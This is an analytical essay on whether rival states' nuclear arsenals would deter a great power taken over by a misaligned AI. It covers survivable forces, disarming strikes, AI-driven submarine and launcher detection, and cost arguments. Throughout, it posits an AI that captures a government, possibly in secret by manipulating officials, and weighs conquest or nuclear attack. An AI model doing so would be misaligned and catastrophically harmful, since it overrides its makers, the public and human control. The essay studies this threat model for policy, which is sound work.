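# Other States' Nuclear Second-Strike Forces as a Check on an AI-Controlled Great Power

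## The scenario and the terms of nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack or other hostile act by threatening nuclear retaliation. It depends on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and inflict devastating damage in return. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and strategists have studied how human leaders behave under such threats for some eighty years. A newer question is whether other states' nuclear weapons would restrain a great power controlled by a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and the public did not intend and would not accept. The answer depends partly on engineering, such as how well a submarine can hide, and partly on what an AI has to lose and what frightened governments would do.

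### The scenario

Suppose that a misaligned AI makes or steers the main decisions of one great power, including those about its army, industry and nuclear arsenal. It might rule openly or work through officials who still sign the orders. That great power is the captured state. The outside states are the nuclear-armed states that the AI does not control and that human leaders still run.

The scenario also assumes that outside governments know, or strongly suspect, that an AI controls the great power. This is optimistic, since an AI that had taken over a government in secret would have good reason to stay hidden. But a government that suspected nothing would keep trying to deter the leaders it thought were still in charge, and its threats would influence the AI only by luck.

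No great power is under AI control yet. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the yearly survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), find that AI is already used in many systems of nuclear command and control (the sensors, people, procedures and communications through which a state detects attack and orders nuclear use). They assume that it is used there mainly for predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than launch authority or targeting. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), is more worried. Kimball describes the US, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command, and notes that the "human in the loop" principle for nuclear launches has growing support but no agreed definition or accountability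 mechanism. Keeping a human in the loop would not rule out the scenario, because an AI that controls what a president reads and whom the president trusts may be able to steer the president's decisions without having the launch codes.

### Strikes, targets and survival

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening harm that would outweigh what the act would gain. It does not physically prevent the act. A missile submarine, for example, cannot hold a border and can only deter an invasion by threatening retaliation.

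A first strike is the opening nuclear attack, and a second strike is retaliation by the state that was attacked. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that direct them, while countervalue attacks target what the opponent values, traditionally its cities and people. A state that strikes first has a strong reason to choose counterforce, because the missiles it destroys cannot be used to retaliate. The state that strikes second may find the attacker's silos already empty, so it mainly threatens cities.

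Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain the standard logic of nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that covers AI risk. As long as each side can absorb an attack and still do unacceptable damage in return, striking first is suicidal. Contests between nuclear states then depend less on who has the stronger economy or the bigger arsenal and more on who is willing to take the greater risk, which Winter-Levy calls the "balance of nerves". Winter-Levy estimates that the US economy is around fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still cannot push Russia very far on matters Moscow considers vital.

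Deterrence therefore depends on how many warheads would still work after the worst attack an opponent could mount, which in turn depends on where they are kept. A ballistic missile submarine, which carries long-range nuclear missiles and relies on staying hidden, is the hardest to attack. A mobile launcher, a road or rail vehicle carrying a missile, survives by moving and hiding. A silo is a hardened shaft in a fixed location. According to Kristensen and Korda, one missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, and Russia and the United States give this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. High alert permits launch on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an attack, before the attacking warheads have landed. China seems to be moving toward the same practice. The US Defense Department believes that Chinese satellites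 can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

Aircraft are vulnerable on the ground. In 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged several of Russia's nuclear bombers with drones.

A comparison of Britain and China shows how little the headline totals can tell. China has nearly three times as many warheads. Yet Britain always has a submarine at sea with about 40 warheads aboard, whereas China keeps most of its warheads in storage, apart from their missiles, and on SIPRI's very uncertain estimate had perhaps 34 with operational forces in January 2026. If an attack came without warning, the two might have a similar number ready to fire. (With a few days' notice China could load many more.)

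### Who holds what

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Usable" warheads exclude retired ones awaiting dismantlement. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Usable warheads | Deployed | Main means of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 missile submarines; 324 silo and mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles; 60 bombers; many shorter-range weapons |
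| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 missile submarines; 400 missiles in silos; 65 bombers; bombs for fighter aircraft |
| China | 620 | 34 | 6 missile submarines; about 475 silo and mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles; 300 for intermediate-range missiles, a third of them with a nuclear role; 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 missile submarines; 50 fighter aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 missile submarines |
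| India | 190 | 12 | 3 missile submarines; 88 land-based launchers; 48 aircraft |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 land-based launchers; 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 50 land-based missiles; 50 aircraft; possibly cruise missiles on 5 submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles; no operational missile submarine |

That makes about 9,745 usable warheads, including 4,012 that are deployed. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put China's total at about 600 in July, slightly below the January estimate that two of them had made for SIPRI. It is clearer that China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state, though SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened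 escalation risks* (2026) adds that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile.

No treaty now caps any of these arsenals. New START, the last such treaty between Washington and Moscow, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* recounts that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the caps. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep the central limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no formal answer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Russia has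 since said it will keep to the limits as long as the United States does.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has long refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, but this time Xi left out the usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first.

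The treaty's lapse matters for the scenario because both large nuclear powers could deploy more warheads without building any. The United States keeps about 1,930 usable warheads in storage. Each of its silo missiles carries one warhead, though half could carry three. On paper, a captured United States could roughly double its deployed force with what it already owns. The outside states would no longer have treaty declarations to compare with their satellite observations.

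### Which great power is captured

If the United States is the captured state, the outside states hold about 6,000 usable warheads, nearly three quarters of them Russian. Europe would depend on Russia and China for much of the check on the AI. Britain would keep the Trident missiles already aboard its submarines, but these come from a pool shared with the US Navy, and Britain would depend on the captured state to maintain them. France builds its own missiles. The United States also probably has 100 to 120 bombs in its custody at air bases in Europe, so the AI would have weapons on the soil of outside states or their allies.

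A captured Russia would start with the largest arsenal and face about 5,300 warheads held by other states, most of them American. But it would have a weak industrial base, since Reuters puts the Russian economy at barely a tenth of China's. An AI that wanted to find every American submarine or build a large missile defence would have to work from that base or expand it first, so the outside states might have more time than in the other two cases.

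If the AI controlled China, the United States and Russia would remain outside its control, with more than 8,000 usable warheads between them. Even if all 620 of China's warheads were ready to fire, they could cover the 400 American silos and little else, leaving Russia's force untouched. For now, the AI could not disarm every other nuclear state with a nuclear first strike. It would need another way to neutralise their forces or a much larger arsenal, and China already has more intercontinental missile launchers than either the United States or Russia.

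### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Lalwani, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, names three ways in which a state could escape retaliation.

- It could destroy the weapons. Strategists call this a disarming or "splendid" first strike, and it requires the location of every submarine and mobile launcher as well as every silo.
- It could stop the order to fire, by disabling the command networks that carry decisions to the crews. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, mention one weak point of this kind: in the United States only the president can order a launch, so an assassination might leave a gap until the successor is clear.
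- It could intercept the warheads in flight with missile defences good enough that the threat of retaliation loses its force.

An attacker can combine these methods, and their effects multiply. Russia has roughly 1,600 strategic warheads on ballistic missiles. If a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, a broken command network prevented the launch of half of the rest, and defences stopped half of those launched, about 40 would arrive. If each stage eliminated 90 per cent, one or two would arrive. These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats each warhead's survival as independent, when in fact warheads survive or are lost in batches, since a single overlooked submarine can carry dozens. Still, the calculation shows why each method deserves attention even if none would be enough alone, and why the defender cares so much about the few weapons that are hardest to find.

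### What the check requires

Suppose the captured state is weighing some act of conquest. In the simplest model of deterrence, the AI holds back if

*s* × *w* × *C* > *G*

Here *s* is the probability that enough of the outside force survives and gets through, *w* is the probability that outside leaders then use it, *C* is the loss this would cause, as the AI values it, and *G* is what the AI expects to gain from the act. The check therefore works only if enough of the force survives and gets through, outside leaders would use it, and the AI would then lose something it cares about. If any of these conditions fails completely, the other two cannot make up for it.

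For human leaders, *C* is so large that even a modest chance of retaliation has usually seemed enough to deter them, so analysts could concentrate on *s*. Nobody knows what *C* is for a misaligned AI. It could be close to zero if the AI is indifferent to the population it governs, or very large if its plans depend on data centres, power stations and factories that a retaliatory strike would destroy.

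Writers take four positions on these conditions, though much of their work assumes that human leaders control the superior AI, so its conclusions apply only partly to an AI that no human controls. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think the deterrent would probably hold, because even a state far ahead in AI would struggle to eliminate every means of retaliation and would have to restrain itself for fear of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a large enough lead would remove the deterrent, because superintelligent systems could use sensors to find an adversary's weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib are unsure about that claim, but they worry that the deterrent might survive and still not contain the leading power, because nuclear threats are believable only over vital interests and leave room for proxy wars and expansion elsewhere. The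 fourth position is that threats to kill a population will not deter an AI that places no value on the people in it.

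## The case that other states' arsenals would still deter

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, expect nuclear deterrence to hold even though AI will add to the economic and military power of whoever leads in it. The political scientist James Fearon agrees in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an opponent's cities without first beating its army. Fearon argues that even an attacker with far better drones and soldiers therefore remains in danger unless it can disarm its opponent in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence, and that AI is unlikely to make either possible.

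Fearon argues that there is little point in discussing policy if a superintelligent system may be credited with any power that physics permits, so it makes sense to look for limits on what it could do. Randomness is one limit. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can predict the choice before the order goes out. A submarine captain could pick a patrol route the same way. Prediction also breaks down for one-off events that have many interacting parts and no earlier trials to learn from, such as a disarming first strike.

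Fearon allows one exception, for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail another country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear forces. Fearon is "not sure what could be done" in that case, but considers it a remote possibility. It is arguably less remote if an AI has already captured one great power, since it may have done so by manipulating officials.

### Everything at once, without a rehearsal

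Suppose a captured United States wants to disarm Russia. It has to locate the submarines, the mobile launchers, the bombers, some of which may be in the air, and any hidden stores of weapons that crews could load onto the bombers. It needs all these locations at the same moment, because a launcher can move from one forest to another within a day. Then it has to hit everything, including the silos, within minutes or hours while Russia tries to interfere. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even if the attack destroyed everything else, a single surviving submarine would probably deny the United States any meaningful victory.

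AI could improve both the search for a rival's nuclear weapons and the plan to destroy them, but the plan would still depend on a huge amount of hardware and thousands of separate steps working as intended. Fearon cannot see how an AI could reliably estimate the chance of success when nobody can test the whole operation. By contrast, the operators of a national air traffic system, which is also very complex, run it every day and fix what goes wrong. Winter-Levy points out that cyberattacks are just as hard to test. Trying out malware on a rival's nuclear command network might look like the start of a war, so the attacker has to practise on a model of the network, even though the rival keeps its design secret.

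Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Lalwani asks whether the president would believe this and, if so, would launch hundreds or thousands of warheads on that basis.

The defender also has cheap ways to make an attack harder, many of which need no advanced AI. It can put nets over roads, build decoys or make its launchers drive faster. Fearon mentions more drastic options, such as keeping missile submarines in a large lake or hiding bombs in the attacker's territory before a war. The defender only has to keep the attacker in doubt, because the attacker needs to be close to certain that a first strike would succeed.

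These measures carry risks. Forces set to launch faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing its communications may let junior officers decide when to fire. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that states with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to use AI in nuclear operations in dangerous ways. That would be particularly bad in this scenario because it could give the AI in the captured state more software to attack.

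Countermeasures also take time, and Winter-Levy accepts that the argument depends on this. If AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals adapt, a window of vulnerability opens. Something similar happened during parts of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was slow to adapt its submarines and the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike. A defender might not notice the next window. Other states would see an attacker filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not see it getting much better at analysing data it already collects. The argument that rivals will adapt is therefore weakest against a sudden improvement in software.

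### The odds against ten submarines

Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten (0.95^10), which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each. If the state also has a hundred mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of them, its chance of destroying everything falls from about 60 to about 22 per cent.

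Independence is a strong assumption, however, because submarines of one class make similar noises and an attacker would probably hunt them all with the same sensors and software. Suppose instead that the attack depends on one new detection method, which has a 95 per cent chance of working and, if it works, lets the attacker find and destroy all ten submarines. Each submarine still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still half a submarine, but there is now a 95 per cent chance that none survive and a 5 per cent chance that all ten do.

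| Outcome | Ten independent hunts | One method that finds all or none |
|---|---|---|
| No submarine survives | 59.9% | 95% |
| Exactly one survives | 31.5% | 0% |
| Two to nine survive | 8.6% | 0% |
| All ten survive | Almost 0% | 5% |

A detection method that works against every submarine would remove most of the protection that having many seems to give. But if the method fails, perhaps because the defender has learned to fool it, the attacker faces the whole force. An attacker that would find retaliation by even one submarine intolerable should still prefer this method, because it fails 5% of the time instead of 40%. But more sensors of the same kind could not raise the attacker's odds of success above its confidence that the method works at all, and it would have to base that confidence on models nobody has tested in war.

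A method for finding submarines would not find trucks in tunnels, so the attacker would need several breakthroughs. That is good protection against any single invention, but weaker protection against an AI that speeds up research in every field, because the AI might produce breakthroughs against submarines, launchers and command networks at about the same time.

### Deception and hard computations

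Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, has a more general reason to doubt that an attacker could find all of an opponent's forces. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that AI could greatly affect nuclear stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe. In a review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), the computer security scholar Herbert Lin picks out two reasons why extra sensors will not give a complete picture of those forces.

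A state searching for another's missile launchers may have wrong data, because enemy agents plant false reports and sensors fail. Its analysts need a theory of which data to trust, but they can't confirm that theory from the data, since any evidence for it could also be false. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that AI makes this problem worse for the searching side. They describe pairs of programs in which one generates fakes and the other tries to spot them, so that both improve. Such programs had already made convincing photographs of imaginary people, and a military version could produce false sensor readings of a missile launcher. They call automated planners of this sort "fog of war machines".

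Geist and Blumenthal expect the hider to benefit more than the finder. A state has full records of its own forces, so it can work out which fakes will be convincing, while its opponent has only partial information. Lin similarly argues that a defender can test countermeasures by simulating an attack on its own systems, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what the defender will do. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report that Geist co-wrote, advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit deception. However, Geist and Blumenthal do not claim that deception always favours the defender, and a captured state could use the same tools to hide its preparations for a strike.

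The other reason, from theoretical computer science, is that tracking many identical vehicles can take too much computation. If a satellite photographs twenty identical trucks, and on its next pass photographs twenty trucks in different places, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match the two sets. Known algorithms find the best match quickly for two passes, but no known algorithm is fast in every case for three or more, and each extra pass multiplies the number of possible histories of the trucks' movements. New data rules out some of these histories but also adds to the computation, and someone planning a disarming strike cannot wait years for the answer. Geist concludes that no computer, however powerful, can be counted on to lift the fog of war.

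Lin admires the book but notes two gaps in this second argument. The proof that the problem is hard covers only the worst cases, and those that arise in practice may be easier. Approximate answers can also take far less computing than exact ones. Winter-Levy, who agrees with Geist about deterrence, hesitates to call the problem intractable. The point about false data seems stronger, since a better algorithm is of limited help when an enemy has designed the evidence. Approximate answers are also more useful to an attacker that would settle for destroying most of a force than to one that must destroy all of it.

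### What history can show

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union with them. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders held back for political and ethical reasons. They thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. So a government may decline to use a weapon that only it has, but the episode is not evidence that nuclear retaliation deters, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Doubts about winning quickly may also have contributed to the restraint, since the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have pushed deep into western Europe.

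North Korea is a closer match. According to Fearon, its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's. Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economies at about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Before nuclear weapons, a state this weak would have needed a great power to protect it. North Korea is now fairly safe from invasion without one, and American pressure has not stopped its weapons programme. Its arsenal is the smallest of the nine nuclear states, which supports the claim that a small arsenal can be enough to deter.

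It is hard to say how much of North Korea's safety comes from its warheads. Fearon acknowledges in a note that Seoul is close enough to the border to be dangerously exposed to conventional missiles. That danger predates North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, by which time the regime had already survived for more than half a century. Kim Jong Un also plausibly cares more about staying in power than anyone else cares about removing him. North Korea's opponents have had more money and better conventional forces, but as far as anyone knows, they have never had a dependable way to find all its missiles. The case is therefore good evidence that wealth alone does not overcome a nuclear deterrent, but it does not show what would happen if the weapons became easy to find.

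Winter-Levy also mentions the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These are a reason not to equate technology with political control, but they provide little evidence about deterrence because neither opponent had nuclear weapons.

### Whether anything short of total success matters

The argument so far assumes that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this is the dominant view among academics, but that US policy has long rejected it. On the academic view, how many weapons a strike destroys hardly matters unless the attacker can be confident of destroying practically all of them. If a strike eliminated 90 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about 180 would remain, and Russia could still destroy the attacker's cities. Preparing for such a strike would be pointless, and also dangerous because it would frighten the other side.

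Supporters of damage limitation, the policy of reducing the harm an opponent's retaliation could do, think there is an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also argue that a state's threats to escalate are more credible if its opponent thinks the state could limit the damage. This could matter in a nuclear crisis, which Fearon likens to an auction in risk, because a state that expects to lose two cities can bid higher than one that expects to lose twenty.

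The dispute matters more in practice for China than for Russia. If China were an outside state and an attack came without warning, destroying 90 per cent of its roughly 34 deployed warheads would leave three or four. If all 620 of its usable warheads were deployed, the same success rate would leave 62. An AI that could not disarm Russia might therefore still gain much freedom to threaten China, at least until China put more of its warheads on missiles.

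Fearon accepts that AI could reduce the expected damage from retaliation, but doubts that this would tempt a leader into a planned attack. Fearon worries more about a crisis, in which each side might fear that the other was about to strike first. Winter-Levy leaves the dispute open, calling it political because what counts as unacceptable damage depends on the stakes and the leaders. The academic view is therefore hard to apply to a misaligned AI. If the AI minded the loss of cities much less than a president would, 180 surviving warheads might not be enough to deter it.

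Fearon writes about governments run by people and says outright that the essay offers no considered view on AI systems with their own agency. A misaligned AI would have just as much ocean to search for submarines as a human government, and no more chance to rehearse a strike. The political restraints are less certain to apply. A misaligned AI might not care about looking like the aggressor, and whether it would share a president's fear of an untested gamble depends on what it values. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also count on slow military bureaucracies to delay the use of any breakthrough. An AI that already directed the ministries and factories might face less of that delay, although it would still have to build the hardware.

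## The case that a large AI lead would remove the deterrent

Some writers think a state with a large enough lead in AI could build far more for the same money and finish before anyone else had adapted. That would weaken the argument that the deterrent will last because an attacker would have to build so much and its rivals would have so long to respond.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) was an early statement of this view, arguing that sensors and swarms of tiny drones could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works out detailed scenarios for superhuman AI, told 80,000 Hours that threats to nuclear deterrence "come into play" once AI can automate both its own improvement and the development of other technologies. He therefore ties the danger to a stage of AI progress rather than to any one weapon. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the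 Foundation for American Innovation, has since made a more detailed version of the argument, mostly about cost.

Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether Aschenbrenner is right, and they give several reasons for doubt. A nuclear weapon is 1940s technology that can work without a computer. The weapons are not networked, so hackers cannot reach them directly, and seawater limits how far usable information from a submarine's engine noise can travel. But they accept that an AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. They think the most common mistake in writing about AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the second most common is to assume that it could do anything.

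### A faster route to every weapon

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of advantage that an AI-designed "superweapon" might give. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear forces stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the nuclear deterrent as well. They suggest this could come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, a way of locating every mobile launcher, a missile defence that stops any retaliation, or weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

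This is a thin forecast because Hendrycks and colleagues say what such weapons might do without estimating their cost or probability. Geist and Blumenthal expect one item on their list, the "fog of war machine", to help the side that is hiding. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the Aztecs had no means of destroying Spanish cities, and the dispute here is whether the weaker state would still be able to destroy its rival's cities.

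Their more general claim, that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation and not just add one more weapon, is harder to dismiss. If they are right, the attacker's need for several separate breakthroughs gives the defender little protection.

### Six requirements and their price

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) begins with six things a disarming strike must achieve at the same time. The table lists them with the means of achieving each that Pimpale thinks AI could make affordable by the mid-2030s.

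| Requirement | What cheaper engineering might supply |
|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Submarine-launched missiles on low, fast paths that cover 2,000 km in ten minutes; software attacks that delay or confuse the warning system |
| Find and destroy submarines | Large fleets of radar and laser satellites; underwater drones that keep following a submarine once it is found |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
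| Destroy every silo | Faster and more accurate missiles |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Warheads accurate enough to be small, with deaths in the tens of thousands instead of millions |

Pimpale's central claim is that all of this is physically possible. The requirements have protected the deterrent because meeting them on the necessary scale has cost too much. If AI takes over most of the intellectual labour in designing and building military hardware, the cost could fall tenfold, and the attacker could afford several of these projects at once.

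Money is not the only obstacle. Even with more of it, an attacker could not rehearse the strike against the real target, which is Fearon's main objection. Pimpale also treats the taboo, which is a political and moral restraint, as an engineering problem by assuming that leaders would accept a strike that killed fewer people. That is a large assumption about human leaders, but it may be unnecessary for a misaligned AI, which might never have felt the taboo.

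The cost argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If a state spends $100 million on 100 more missiles, its opponent must spend $1 billion to cancel them. The opponent loses this race unless it is more than ten times as rich or as willing to pay. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million, the opponent can cancel the same 100 missiles for $10 million, and the state that relies on missiles loses the race instead.

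The interceptor in this example becomes a hundred times cheaper, whereas Pimpale forecasts that military hardware will become ten times cheaper. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. That would still be a great change, since a richer state could then outspend a poorer one, but it would not give the defender a cost advantage. Even parity requires that one interceptor reliably stops one missile. If stopping each missile took ten interceptors, the price of an interceptor would have to fall to $100,000 for the defender to break even.

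### Where the savings would have to come from

Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development, mostly on engineers, and 21 to 22 per cent on administration, sales, legal work and compliance. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, which covers materials, components, welding, assembly, launch operations and some office work.

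If AI made everything in the first two categories free, the companies would still have the direct costs, so their total spending would fall by a factor of two or three. This assumption is generous, because research budgets also pay for propellant and test stands. To cut spending by a factor of ten, AI would also have to eliminate between two thirds and four fifths of the direct costs, and to cut it by a factor of a hundred, about 97 per cent.

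Pimpale answers that direct costs include a lot of hidden office work, because every supplier also employs engineers and administrators. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, while the camera, housing and electronics inside may cost a few thousand. Research and qualification testing account for most of the difference. Defence products also require heavy paperwork and staff with security clearances, so their costs might fall further. This reply is fair for design and paperwork but weaker for testing, because somebody still has to shake the device, heat it and put it in a vacuum.

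The two companies also make few rockets, so each rocket carries a large share of the design costs. A missile shield would spread those costs over far more units. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer essay, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If designing the interceptor cost $5 billion (an invented figure), each one would carry $50,000 of that, so free design work would take only 0.5% off a price of $10 million. Nearly all the saving would have to come from production. Mass production lowers prices even without AI, and it could also make the defender's missiles and decoys cheaper.

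So cheap intellectual labour should help an attacker most with things that are hard to design and needed in small numbers, such as new sensors, better guidance systems or software. It should help less with producing the huge quantities of identical hardware that a missile shield needs. Pimpale's forecast deliberately leaves out progress in robotics. An AI that could also run factories with few workers would cut costs further, though it would first have to build those factories.

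The physical scale would be a problem even if every item were cheap. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival. Building 100,000 interceptors in that time would mean building 55 to 137 a day. If one rocket could carry 50 of them, the state would need 2,000 launches, which is more than one a day for five years. Bigger rockets would reduce the number of launches, but factories, propellant plants and launch pads take time to build, and faster design would shorten only part of that time.

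The argument so far also assumes that the defender's costs stay the same. If both sides' costs fell by a factor of ten, the ratio between them would not change, so the argument holds only if the attacker has much better AI than the defender. In that case, Pimpale expects the defender's most obvious response, building more silos, submarines and launchers, to work for a while and then fail, because each addition would cost the defender more than it would cost the attacker to counter. The defender could also try to close the gap by disrupting the leader's AI programme, but only if it acted early. A treaty might cap satellites, interceptors or the compute used for military research, though the leading state would have little reason to sign.

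Some responses do not depend on the ratio. Goldstein and Salib describe a state that hides a nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threatens to detonate all of it there, which might cause a nuclear winter. Interceptors could not stop these weapons because they would never be launched. The threat would be extremely dangerous, and it would deter only an opponent that cared about the consequences.

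Pimpale mainly considers one attacker and one defender, and leaves out the smaller nuclear states for lack of space, but notes that alliances might force an attacker to neutralise several arsenals at once. A captured state would have to do that from the start. If it disarmed China but missed Russia, or the single British submarine on patrol, it would still be open to retaliation.

### When progress outruns adaptation

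A second argument builds on Winter-Levy's concession that rivals may adapt too slowly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that technology used to advance slowly enough for rival states to invest in protecting their retaliatory forces in time, but that an AI that automated military research might put one state years or decades ahead.

The size of the danger depends on how long the attacker takes to field a new capability, how long the defender takes to notice, and how long the defender then takes to respond. Suppose a new tracking system takes fifteen years to field, and the defender notices after five years and needs another ten to respond. Both sides finish at the same time, so the defender is never exposed. If AI cuts the attacker's programme to three years, and the defender notices after one but still needs ten to respond, the defender is exposed for eight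 years. If the defender's own AI cuts the response to two years, both sides again finish at the same time.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The ten years to 2040 would then bring a century of progress at the old rate. The US Navy is planning twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines, which are meant to serve for decades. Before the last of them made its first patrol, sensing technology would already be fifty years ahead of what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The paper presents this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. It shows how sensing could improve faster than a country can replace its submarines, since a navy that learned in 2038 that its submarines were too noisy could not have a new fleet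 by 2040.

Undersea sensing might not advance ten times as fast, however. Pimpale, who is otherwise optimistic about AI, points out that a research programme eventually runs short of experiments rather than ideas. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. If sea trials and construction take 40 per cent of a programme's time, infinitely fast thinking makes the programme at most two and a half times faster. A tenfold speedup is possible only if the physical work takes no more than a tenth of the original time. AI might reduce the physical work somewhat by simulating trials or choosing more informative ones. But ocean simulations still need real measurements, and developers have to test a new sensor against submarines whose captains are trying to avoid it.

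The defender also has physical limits, and they could be worse than the attacker's, because replacing a fleet of submarines takes longer than improving the software used to find them. But a defender can sometimes respond without replacing the fleet, by changing patrol areas, adding decoys or keeping more submarines at sea.

### How exposed Soviet forces were

During the Cold War, one side was able to find nuclear forces that the other was trying to hide. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that analysts have greatly overestimated how well submarines and mobile missiles were hidden.

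Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to enter the Atlantic to threaten the United States. Their route took them between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy could roughly locate them with listening arrays on the seabed. A quieter American submarine then moved in behind and followed, sometimes for the Soviet boat's whole patrol. Historians have called the late 1960s and early 1970s the "happy time" of the American submarine force. Its submarines trailed Soviet boats so often that in 1970 alone they collided with the boats they were following at least three times.

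The Soviet Union responded with longer-range missiles. The first Delta-class submarine went to sea in 1972 with a missile that could fly 4,210 nautical miles, according to *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III*. Delta submarines could reach American targets from waters near home, which Soviet ships and aircraft protected and where the shallow sea made long-range listening difficult. The Soviet Union thus made the Atlantic listening posts much less useful without having to defeat the sonar.

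The Americans regained some of their advantage in the 1980s with temporary listening arrays, reported taps on Soviet naval cables, and ships that towed very sensitive sonar close to these protected areas. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said the Navy could have done "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. It is less clear how long the advantage lasted. In *The Third Battle*, Cote (2000) thinks the American edge against Soviet submarines in general largely lasted until the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear boats arrived in the mid-1980s, and he likens the end of the Cold War to a boxer being saved by the bell.

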